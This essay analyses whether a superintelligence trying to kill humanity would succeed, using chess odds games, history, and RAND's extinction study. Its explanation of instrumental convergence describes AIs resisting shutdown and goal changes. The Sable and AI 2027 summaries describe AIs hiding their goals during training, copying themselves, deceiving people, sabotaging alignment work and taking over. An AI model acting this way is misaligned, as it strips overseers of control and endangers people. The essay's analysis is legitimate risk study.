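# Would a superintelligence that tried to kill humanity be sure to succeed, and must alignment be perfect beforehand?

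## The argument step by step and the terms it uses

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers argue that a machine far more intelligent than people would kill everyone on Earth unless its makers had first given it the right goals. The best-known statement of this view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. Their thesis is that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with an understanding of AI close to today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in full in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

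The qualifier about techniques and understanding is part of the thesis. Engineers create a modern AI by running a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will behave in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method cannot give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, though they don't think the task is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky guesses that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

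The second half of the thesis, "everyone dies", is meant literally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with the book, stresses this in his *Book Review* and would only add "probably" before "dies". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene soon and forcefully.

### Superintelligence, alignment, takeover and extinction

A superintelligence is an AI that substantially surpasses humans at every mental task that matters, including science, strategy and persuasion. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 essay laying out the institute's case, defines it as an AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including military and economic ones. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a machine that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and also one "smarter than humanity collectively". The collective standard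 is much higher, since an AI could outthink any single scientist and still be less capable than eight billion people working together. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the more common term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI with the breadth of human abilities, because people disagree so much about its meaning. In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, they say their warning is about future systems that are smarter than people, not present-day chatbots.

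Alignment is the degree to which an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or people in general, want. The word also refers to the research problem of producing that match, which MIRI divides into choosing the right goal for the AI to learn (outer alignment) and getting a chosen goal into the AI (inner alignment). The online essay *IABIED Book Review* illustrates a failure of inner alignment with an experiment from 2022. Researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game, CoinRun, and always placed the coin at the end of the level during training. When they later put the coin in random places, the AI kept running to the end of the level and rarely collected it. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so the training process had no way to favour one goal over the other.

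An AI that pursues a goal its makers did not intend, as this one did, is misaligned. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do the same on a larger scale, and their main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet it produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and have sex with contraception.

Takeover means that one or more AIs gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse, whether or not anyone dies. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, calls this "total civilizational defeat". Extinction is a stricter term and means that every human dies. Surveys and public statements often combine the two. In 2024 Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave a 10% or greater chance that AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it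 in a similarly drastic and lasting way, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). We can't tell from their answers how many had extinction in mind and how many had permanent loss of control. In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, Collier finds that people who work on AI safety widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but disagree more about whether humans would die out.

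### Why many different goals lead to power

The argument assumes an AI that pursues goals, but not one that hates people or enjoys power. Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to describe how a system behaves, so they say the chess program Stockfish wants to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning. Any system that can finish long and complicated tasks has to keep working towards its target when something gets in the way, and MIRI regards this persistence as essentially the same thing as having a goal. In MIRI's example, an AI has the goal of moving a ball up a hill. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so a capable planner has a reason to prevent shutdown even without an instinct for self-preservation. It has a similar reason to prevent engineers from giving it a new goal, because an AI with a different goal would leave the ball where it was. It also has a reason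 to acquire energy, computers, money and influence, since they all raise its chance of success. People control most of these things at present, and they could also build a second superintelligence with a competing goal. Much the same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to prove theorems or make paperclips. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that very different final goals give an AI reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals.

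On this account, people might die even if killing them was no one's goal. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* discusses an interview in which Yudkowsky compares humanity to ants beneath a building site, where the builders want a skyscraper and give the ants no thought. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends and do not care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect". MIRI mentions machinery that copies itself so fast that its heat and waste make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. The phrase "tries to kill everyone" therefore has to cover two situations. In one, the AI sets out to remove humans because they are rivals or obstacles. In the other, it carries out a different project that no human would survive, and overcomes any resistance.

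### The four steps

With these terms in place, the argument is short:

1. A superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed (the success premise).
2. A superintelligence would try unless its alignment were good enough (the motive premise).
3. Nobody could undo that success, so nobody could correct a failure with the first superintelligence afterwards (the one-try premise).
4. Therefore its alignment must be good enough before anyone runs the first one.

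MIRI makes nearly the same division in *The Problem*, separating the claim that a misaligned superintelligence will be motivated to wipe out humanity from the claim that it will be able to. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the success premise in the book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose" (see the online *Resources for Chapter 6*). They liken the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. MIRI expects that very soon after people build a superintelligence, it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it would succeed in taking over if it tried.

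Proponents of the one-try premise favour a comparison with space flight. Adler, in *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains it with a landing on Mars. Engineers can only approximate Martian atmospheric conditions in their tests, and they learn whether they anticipated them correctly when the craft arrives, too late to change the design. A lost probe costs money and ends careers, but its builders can try again. According to this argument, a failure with a superintelligence would leave no one alive to do so.

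The third premise depends on the first two. If a superintelligence could attack and fail, the survivors could learn from the attack and act on what they learned. If a badly aligned one might leave people alone for long enough, its makers could find and repair the fault. If all three premises are true, the AI defeats people's defences and nobody can correct the mistake afterwards, so survival depends on the goals the AI has when it first runs.

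Step (4) is weaker than the book's thesis because it only states a requirement. Someone could accept it and still be optimistic because they expect engineers to meet the requirement easily. To reach "everyone dies", Yudkowsky and Soares need a further claim, that present techniques and understanding will not produce good enough alignment. *IABIED Book Review* breaks the book into four claims: that general intelligence is extremely powerful, that superintelligence is possible and likely to arrive soon, that aligning it is extremely difficult, and that a misaligned one would cause extinction. It describes the difficulty of alignment as the claim that sophisticated critics contest most. The success, motive and one-try premises are all part of the fourth claim, which the review takes for granted.

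### Where "perfect" and "already" come in

People who restate the argument often say that alignment must be "perfect" and "already" solved. Neither word appears in the four steps above, and each makes the argument more demanding.

In the motive premise (2), "good enough" alignment means alignment good enough that the AI does not try to kill everyone. This makes the premise nearly true by definition until someone specifies how good that is. A strong reading requires perfect alignment, meaning a complete match with human values, so (2) becomes the claim that a superintelligence would try to kill everyone unless its alignment were perfect.

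Two ideas lead readers to think the argument requires perfect alignment. The first is that human values are a small and fragile target. According to *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares think that losing just a few of them, such as the value people place on conscious experience or on novelty, could produce a future that people would find dystopian. The second is that errors in an AI's goals become more dangerous as the AI becomes more capable. MIRI warns that many goals that are safe in a weak AI become dangerous when a very capable one pursues them to the limit, and that a superintelligence with only some of humanity's goals might trample on the rest. Together, these ideas suggest that any gap between the AI's goals and human values could be fatal. But Yudkowsky denies in *AGI Ruin* that he asks for perfection, and the argument's four steps do not require it.

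The conclusion, (4), has a plain reading and a strong one, and the word "already" belongs to the strong one. On the plain reading, the first superintelligence's goals have to be good enough by the time it starts to run, however its makers achieved that. They might have spent years on failures with weaker AIs, or used those AIs as research assistants. On the strong reading, people need a finished solution before they go any further towards superintelligence, because work on weaker systems cannot supply it.

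MIRI has long argued for starting work on alignment early. One reason, according to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, is that building aligned systems requires theory beyond what is needed to build misaligned ones. The agenda was written when its authors thought smarter-than-human AI was perhaps decades away. In *The Problem*, MIRI goes further and asks that nobody build a superintelligence at least until scientists agree that they can do so without destroying humanity. MIRI bases this stronger demand on the claim that many of the problems that matter do not naturally appear in AIs too weak to be dangerous.

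### From Bostrom to the exchange of 2026

By their own account, Yudkowsky has done technical research on the problem since 2001 and Soares since 2013. Kraus's list of the books that preceded theirs begins with *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* also cites. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky set out the argument as a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. The second item, which is close to the success premise, is that a sufficiently powerful mind with some channel for affecting the world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming capabilities. The third is that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time their survival depends on an AI's goals rather than its weakness. Yudkowsky traces practically all of the danger to this third item.

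MIRI published *The Problem* on its own site in February 2025, and it appeared in August on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place. The book followed on 16 September. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander found that the book mostly follows the standard case for AI danger, and he estimated the chance of catastrophe at below 25%.

The argument reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and its competitor OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, called that the week AI safety "hit the big time".

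Later that month Alexander challenged the cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had been sceptical for years. In a comment that Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he described the case for doom as a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". He declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), where he called most of the doom scenarios "preposterous". He also objected to the idea that intelligence is a single quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander replied that he needs only the common-sense claim that each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last and will at some point pass humans.

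Pinker answered at length on 23 November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) opens with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which a superintelligence exterminates humanity in 2030. By Pinker's account, Alexander puts the chance that AI will kill humanity between one in five and one in three, well below the near-certainty in Yudkowsky and Soares's title.

Critics object that the argument implies no safeguard except perfect alignment has any value, although security, monitoring, rival AIs and human resistance might each stop or expose a misaligned system. They also object that it requires a complete solution in advance, when engineers have usually made dangerous technologies safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing what went wrong.

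## Whether greater intelligence guarantees victory

People who argue that a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill humanity usually point to the size of the gap in ability rather than to a particular plan of attack. A beginner playing a chess champion can expect to lose without being able to predict the champion's moves, because anyone who could predict them all would play as well as the champion. Proponents conclude that people facing such a superintelligence could likewise expect to lose without knowing how.

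The inference works in chess because millions of recorded games show that stronger players beat weaker ones. Humanity has never fought a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from the advantages of a digital mind, the fate of other animals, the history of conquest, and chess itself.

### Speed, copies and unfamiliar strategies

An AI no wiser than the best human thinkers could still have an enormous advantage. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2022) imagines a program that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Starting with everything Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it finds special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then adds similar versions of other great minds, each able to work with thousands of copies of itself. He expects such a group to quickly become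 the main intellectual force on Earth, though he grants that its ability to manipulate the physical world would still be limited.

Speed matters most when an opponent has to respond. While a government spends an eight-hour day discussing a threat, a mind running a thousand times faster has the equivalent of eleven months to think. Copying matters because a skilled engineer takes decades to raise and train, while a second copy of a program needs only a computer to run on.

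A more capable opponent may also use methods that the weaker side does not know are possible. In 1930 no general could have prepared for an atomic bomb, because physicists did not discover nuclear fission until 1938. In 1945 two atomic bombs destroyed two cities. But carrying out an idea can require a lot of labor and industrial capacity. The United States needed more than 100,000 workers and several enormous plants to turn fission into a weapon.

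### Other animals and conquered societies

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on human decisions. Proponents of the success premise consider this the clearest case of intelligence beating strength and expect humans to end up in the gorillas' position.

It is less clear how much of human dominance comes from intelligence alone. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people lived in small bands alongside predators that sometimes ate them. Their power over other animals grew enormously in the last few thousand years, without a comparable change in their brains, as they accumulated tools and knowledge and learned to cooperate in large groups. An AI trained on the written record would start without the tools but with much of the knowledge, so it might need much less time than humans did.

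People have also had mixed results when they deliberately tried to wipe out other animals. They have driven many species to extinction, but mostly by hunting them for food or taking their land. They have spent more than a century trying to get rid of rats and malaria-carrying mosquitoes, and both are still common despite being far less intelligent than people. Humans might be much easier to eliminate, because they breed far more slowly than either and are easier to find.

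Wars of conquest are a closer comparison because both sides could plan. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Small groups with better weapons and unfamiliar tactics brought down states of millions. But the Spanish were no more intelligent than their opponents, and they had a lot of help. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, tens of thousands of local allies fought beside Cortés, and the Incas were just emerging from a civil war. These conquests are therefore weak evidence about intelligence as such, though they are good evidence that a small force can defeat a large society by exploiting its divisions and surprising it.

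Better-equipped armies sometimes lost. A Zulu army destroyed a British force at Isandlwana in January 1879, although Britain won the war that summer. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896 and stayed independent for another four decades. A list of only famous conquests exaggerates how often the stronger side wins. Most conquered peoples survived, though often in greatly reduced numbers, so these conquests resemble takeover more than extinction.

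### What a rating gap predicts

Chess allows a more exact treatment. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. If the stronger player leads by *d* points, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. A lead of 800 gives 0.99, and a lead of 1,200 gives 0.999. Every further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten, from 10 to 1, to 100 to 1, to 1,000 to 1. The expected score keeps approaching 1 and never reaches it.

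Real results follow the formula only roughly. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), a paper on the website of the international chess federation FIDE, cites an analysis of 53,305 tournaments from 2010 to 2014 in which scores differed from those in FIDE's official table. In March 2024, FIDE compressed its rating scale to bring results back into line with the table.

Upsets happen even when the rating gap is very large. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) presents a game in which a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beat the elite grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. If Esipenko was rated about 2,700, the usual threshold for a super-GM, the rating formula predicts that Liukasemsarn would score roughly one point in every 130 games against him. Young players often improve faster than their ratings do, so the true gap was probably smaller. Either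 way, the formula predicts a few such results among thousands of unequal games.

A bigger problem for the analogy is that the formula relies on conditions that chess guarantees. Both players start with the same pieces, the rules never change, and both can see the whole board. In a conflict with an AI, humanity would start with nearly all the factories, power stations and soldiers, which counts against the AI. Other differences would favour it. Without fixed rules, an AI could invent a new weapon, which is like a chess player inventing a new piece. Hidden information would hamper both sides, but people might not realise that a conflict had begun.

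### Games in which the engine gives away pieces

Chess players have tested one of these conditions, equal starting material, through odds games, in which the stronger player begins without one or more pieces. Over the past three years, volunteers have adapted the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which plays far better than any human, to play these games against people. One of the volunteers, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, has published many of the results.

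*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) describes an event in which 19 strong club players and masters faced the engine, mostly with an extra rook and with prize money as an incentive. They each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while the engine moved at blitz speed, the pace of games that last a few minutes, and played up to twelve opponents at once on a home computer. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches between the engine and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) covers a harder test, in which the engine gave up its queen in return for only a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games.

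| Engine gives up | Time per player | Human side | Engine's share of points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | A few minutes | Nakamura | 88% (14 of 16) | Kaufman |
| Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | 68% (9.5 of 14) | Kaufman |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | 75% (44.5 of 59) | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | Jerusalem players, average rating 2,166 | 71% (22 of 31) | Leela Chess Zero |
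| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, the prize winner | 41% (14 of 34) | Leela Chess Zero |
| Queen | About a minute | Nakamura | 50% | Kaufman |

Skill made up for much more material than experts had expected. For decades, players assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any computer in a slow game. Nakamura expected the rook to help him much more than the knight had, and the score surprised him. The engines also improved quickly. *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the best earlier result at knight odds came from another engine, Komodo Dragon, which won three games, drew eight and lost ten in three matches against grandmasters.

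Extra material can offset a large gap in chess skill. Kaufman estimates that in slow games against a top engine, a player rated about 2,400 would score evenly with an extra rook, and a player rated about 2,600 would do so with an extra knight. The best engines are rated above 3,500 on lists based on games between engines, a scale only loosely comparable with the human one. If the ratings are taken at face value, a lead of 1,100 points gives the engine an expected score of 0.998 from the normal starting position. By Kaufman's estimate, starting without one rook would reduce that to 0.5.

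Thinking time also matters. Top-50 grandmasters given an extra rook in blitz did so badly that the engine performed like a player rated 2,909. In the slow Jerusalem games it performed at 2,321, almost 600 points lower. An AI that thinks much faster than people would in effect make them play blitz, unless the contest moved slowly enough for them to catch up. Practice helped the human players too, and humanity might not get any before facing a superintelligence. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and said that many earlier games against the queen-odds version had prepared him.

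The engine wins these games by making them complicated. According to the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, keeping up the tension in odds games matters much more than finding the objectively best move, even if it means giving away another pawn or two. The engine also avoids even exchanges because, as Kaufman explains, it's better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it at rook odds with a computer-measured accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. The people who won mostly simplified the position until their extra material decided the game.

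The weaker player can also try to draw. In the forum discussion under Kaufman's report, a player with an online rating of 2,082 posted three draws with an extra rook. In two of them he spent dozens of moves shuffling his king between two squares behind blocked pawns. A draw like this would be enough for humanity, which only needs to survive. But the engine often accepts a draw by repetition when it is behind, because half a point is a good result from a bad position. An AI whose plans required removing people would not have that reason to stop.

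### Pinker's objection and Alexander's reply

Pinker thinks the comparison depends on a mistaken idea of intelligence. In an essay that Aaronson published in 2022, Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". On this definition, nobody is intelligent in general. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a strategy that is good under professional rules may be bad under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that engineers will build better and better gadgets rather than one all-powerful mind.

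He applied this to the accelerated Einstein. The real Einstein resisted parts of quantum physics and thought that only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself. Running him a thousand times faster would produce such advice in seconds without making it better. Pinker repeated the general point in a passage Alexander quotes from his letter of September 2026. He wrote that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

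Other writers share his doubt that intelligence can be placed on a single scale. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, notes that two AI researchers collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and found that no two quite agreed. The philosopher Tim Crane makes a related argument in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026). Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in Rand's voice, reduces the dispute to the question "Smarter at what?"

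Alexander replied in October 2026 by pointing to Pinker's record. In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus had observed that language models could not count the trophies on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker doubted it. Later models solved the trophy problem easily, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but he sees no good argument that it will do so just below human ability.

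Alexander also defends the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, *g*. He cites studies that found similar patterns in rats and primates, and says successive AI models show one too. The models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

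Pinker had anticipated part of this reply. In 2022 he accepted *g* as a useful measurement and compared it to horsepower, which is real but doesn't explain how a car moves. The comparison supports both men, because horsepower predicts the winner of a race on a straight road without any explanation of engines, but it is a poor guide to which car will get across a swamp.

Much of this dispute does not affect the success premise, because a superintelligence is by definition ahead of people on every scale that matters, however many there are. Pinker can still doubt that anyone will build such a system, but Alexander's evidence of steady progress is a strong answer to that doubt. It is a weaker answer to Pinker's other point, about observation and experiment, because an AI could be better than people at every mental task and still lack facts, equipment or time.

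### Experiments and diminishing returns

Pinker told Aaronson that particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials run at a pace set by the physical world, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. If half the time in a research project goes on thinking and half on waiting for results, speeding up the thinking a thousandfold makes the whole project only about twice as fast. If waiting takes up a tenth of the time, the project becomes about ten times as fast.

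He added that a constant speed-up helps little in the search for theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra unit of complexity doubles the number of candidates, a search a thousand times faster can handle theories only ten units more complex, because 2^10 is 1,024. Aaronson answered that his imaginary machine had Einstein's talent for finding short cuts in this search as well as the extra speed.

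Aaronson's answer deals with the search but not the waiting. How much the waiting would protect people depends on what the AI is trying to do. A weapon that relies on new physics or biology may need many tests, which take time and may attract attention. Persuading someone or breaking into a computer relies more on what people already understand, and feedback can come within minutes. A better thinker may also need fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion. Einstein's theories of relativity, for example, drew on measurements that other physicists had already made.

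Richard Hanania, a political writer, has argued that intelligence has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit achieves less than the one before, and that this should affect how people think about AI alignment. These returns fall to zero in noughts and crosses, where a careful child can draw every game against any opponent. They also diminish at the top of ordinary chess, where the best engines mostly draw with each other. The Leela Chess Zero team expects much faster progress in odds chess than is possible in the standard game.

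That contrast suggests that the returns to extra skill depend on how close the opponent already is to perfect play. Extra skill gains nothing against a perfect defender, but it can keep helping against people who make mistakes, even from a very bad starting position. Human institutions make plenty of mistakes, so diminishing returns are less reassuring here than in noughts and crosses. A small advantage can also decide a contest, so a sprinter who improves by less each year may still win every race.

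### Unpredictable systems and the one workable plan

Some things are impossible for any reasoner to predict. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend a forecast by only about ten doublings, or twenty days. Pinker wrote in a 2022 essay that no physical system can foresee the world "down to the last butterfly wing-flap". Wars and economies also contain accidents that no planner can foresee, so a plan that depended on an exact sequence of human reactions would probably fail.

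A capable attacker would avoid such plans, however. It could choose one that works in most circumstances and adjust as events unfold, and unpredictable events can favour whoever reacts faster. The odds engine creates positions in which its opponent is likely to make some mistake, then takes advantage. It doesn't need to know in advance which mistake the opponent will make on move 40.

Proponents add that an attacker needs only one workable plan, while defenders have to block every plan. Suppose 22 independent plans each have a one-in-ten chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. But this assumes that the AI can try them all, and that a failure doesn't reduce its chances on later attempts. If the first failure exposes the AI and people shut it down, its chance of success is only the chance that its best single plan works.

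A superintelligence might consider thousands of plans in private and carry out only the best. But it would have to rely on its own estimates, and a plan can look best because the planner has overlooked a flaw. An attack with several stages also has to succeed at each one. If it has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of working, the chance that they all work is only about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. Greater intelligence should improve the odds at each step, find plans with fewer steps and prepare substitutes for steps that fail. These are good reasons to expect a very capable attacker to do well, but some chance of failure would remain.

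### How large the gap would have to be

Neither these comparisons nor the definition of superintelligence gives a value for *d* in a conflict between an AI and humanity. A chess player rated 100 points above the world champion would be better than every human but have an expected score of only 0.64 against the champion. An AI with a similar lead at every mental task might well lose to a humanity that held nearly all the material resources and had time to think. An AI with the lead that today's chess engines have over grandmasters would be far more dangerous.

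Chess programs took decades to surpass the best human players by a wide margin. The first ones, in the 1950s, played like beginners. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but more than 25 years passed before an engine could give leading grandmasters a rook and still win most of the points. AI in general may advance much faster. Even so, "superintelligence" covers everything from the first system that clearly outperforms people to one as far ahead of them as the engine Leela now is at chess, and the case that a superintelligence would succeed in killing humanity is much stronger for the more capable system.

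The analogies therefore support a strong presumption that an AI far enough ahead of humanity would win, even if it started with few material resources, but they do not make its victory certain or show how large a lead it would need. Players of odds chess overestimated for decades how much safety an extra rook gave them, and they learned its real value only by playing.

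## What killing every human would take

An AI could "succeed" against humanity in four senses. It could kill a large share of the population but leave working governments. It could bring down industry, trade and government, so that the survivors lived as people did centuries ago. It could take lasting control of the world while most people stayed alive. Or it could kill everyone, which the success premise literally requires.

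These outcomes differ in whether people could try again. After mass deaths, people could still shut down the AI and build a better one. After a collapse, they might be able to do the same within a few generations, especially if the AI had stopped working along with everything else. After a lasting takeover they could not, even if nobody had died. The one-try premise therefore requires only a lasting takeover, while the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, requires extinction.

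In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future but may remain numerous and prosperous. They argue that evidence for one is not evidence for another. An AI that could wreck the world's institutions would still need a way to kill the survivors.

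### The last survivors

More than eight billion people are alive today. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, estimates in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000. It would have to kill about 99.9999% to leave fewer than 10,000.

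A disease also has to reach people before it can kill them. One that was always fatal but infected only 99% of the population would leave more than 80 million survivors. They would include people on remote islands, at polar stations and in submarines, and others who isolated themselves when they heard the news. Each remaining group would probably be harder to reach than the one before, and the attacker could no longer rely on surprise.

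People who survived the attack might still die out later. RAND's researchers, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, warn that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review, notes that some ancient cataclysms might wipe out humans if they happened now. Disasters on that scale are very rare, so survivors would probably have a long time to recover, unless the AI was still looking for them.

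### Two published scenarios

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI that a fictional company called Galvanic has just trained. Galvanic has it work on famous mathematical problems for a night, using enormous computing power. Sable solves some of them and works out that it would get more of what it wants outside its makers' control. It hides this conclusion during further training, copies itself onto other computers, and earns and steals money. It gets people to do physical work by hiring and deceiving them.

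With their help, Sable spreads a disease that later causes cancer in much of the world's population, then offers treatments. Governments give AI more computers to develop cures, and robots replace the missing workers. Sable uses this growing industry to make itself far more intelligent and to invent microscopic machines that copy themselves. The machines' waste heat eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable, and the remaining people die as a side effect. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the story as an illustration and expect the real events to be different.

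*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario as a best guess about what the next few years might look like. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research until one system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 has goals its makers did not intend, and researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their alignment work. The scenario then splits into a hopeful "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending.

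In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. This successor wins the trust of officials, and both countries let their AIs build robot factories and weapons to keep up with each other. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a peace deal that replaces them both with Consensus-1, a jointly designed system. Consensus-1 expands around people until mid-2030, when it decides that they are in the way. Biological weapons kill most people within hours, and drones find the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

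| Step | Sable | Race ending of *AI 2027* | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding its goals | Keeps them through further training | Raises suspicion but stays in use | Stronger forms of behaviour that researchers have seen in experiments |
| Gaining resources | Copies itself and obtains money | Runs research and security for its makers | Existing computers and institutions |
| Acting in the physical world | Hires and deceives people, then uses robots | Robots that governments order | Existing labour at first, then much better robots |
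| Making people unnecessary | Disease removes workers and robots replace them | An arms race produces a robot economy | New pathogens (Sable) and an industry that runs without people |
| Killing everyone | Heat from machines that copy themselves | Biological weapons followed by drones | Inventions in both cases, though drones already exist |

In both stories, people hand over much of their industry to the AI before they realise it is an enemy, so neither shows an AI with few resources winning a war against an alert humanity. Most of the inventions come late, when the AI already has laboratories, robots and enormous computing power. Someone who thinks the microscopic machines are impossible therefore has a reason to doubt that Sable would kill everyone in this way, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would take over.

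Both stories are also less likely than the general claim they illustrate, because each added detail could turn out differently. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects most strongly to the scenario's account of the killing itself. He calls the biological attack "far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes", partly because the scenario gives only one side the benefits of advanced AI.

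### RAND's search for a method

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 study led by Vermeer, tested the success premise more directly. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by examining three threats: nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate.

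They considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear war. A government could give an AI a part in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. None of these led to extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries hold, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

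Disease worried the team more. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would need another way to reach them. The researchers could not determine whether this was likely to cause extinction, but could not rule it out.

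The climate case came closest to refuting their hypothesis. They expected people to survive even much faster warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving towards the poles. But factories can make much more powerful greenhouse gases, some of which stay in the atmosphere for centuries or longer. A few hundred megatons of these, less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The team called this "a true extinction threat", though they found it unclear what AI would contribute. An AI would have to produce the gases on an enormous scale and hide why it was doing so from people who monitor the atmosphere.

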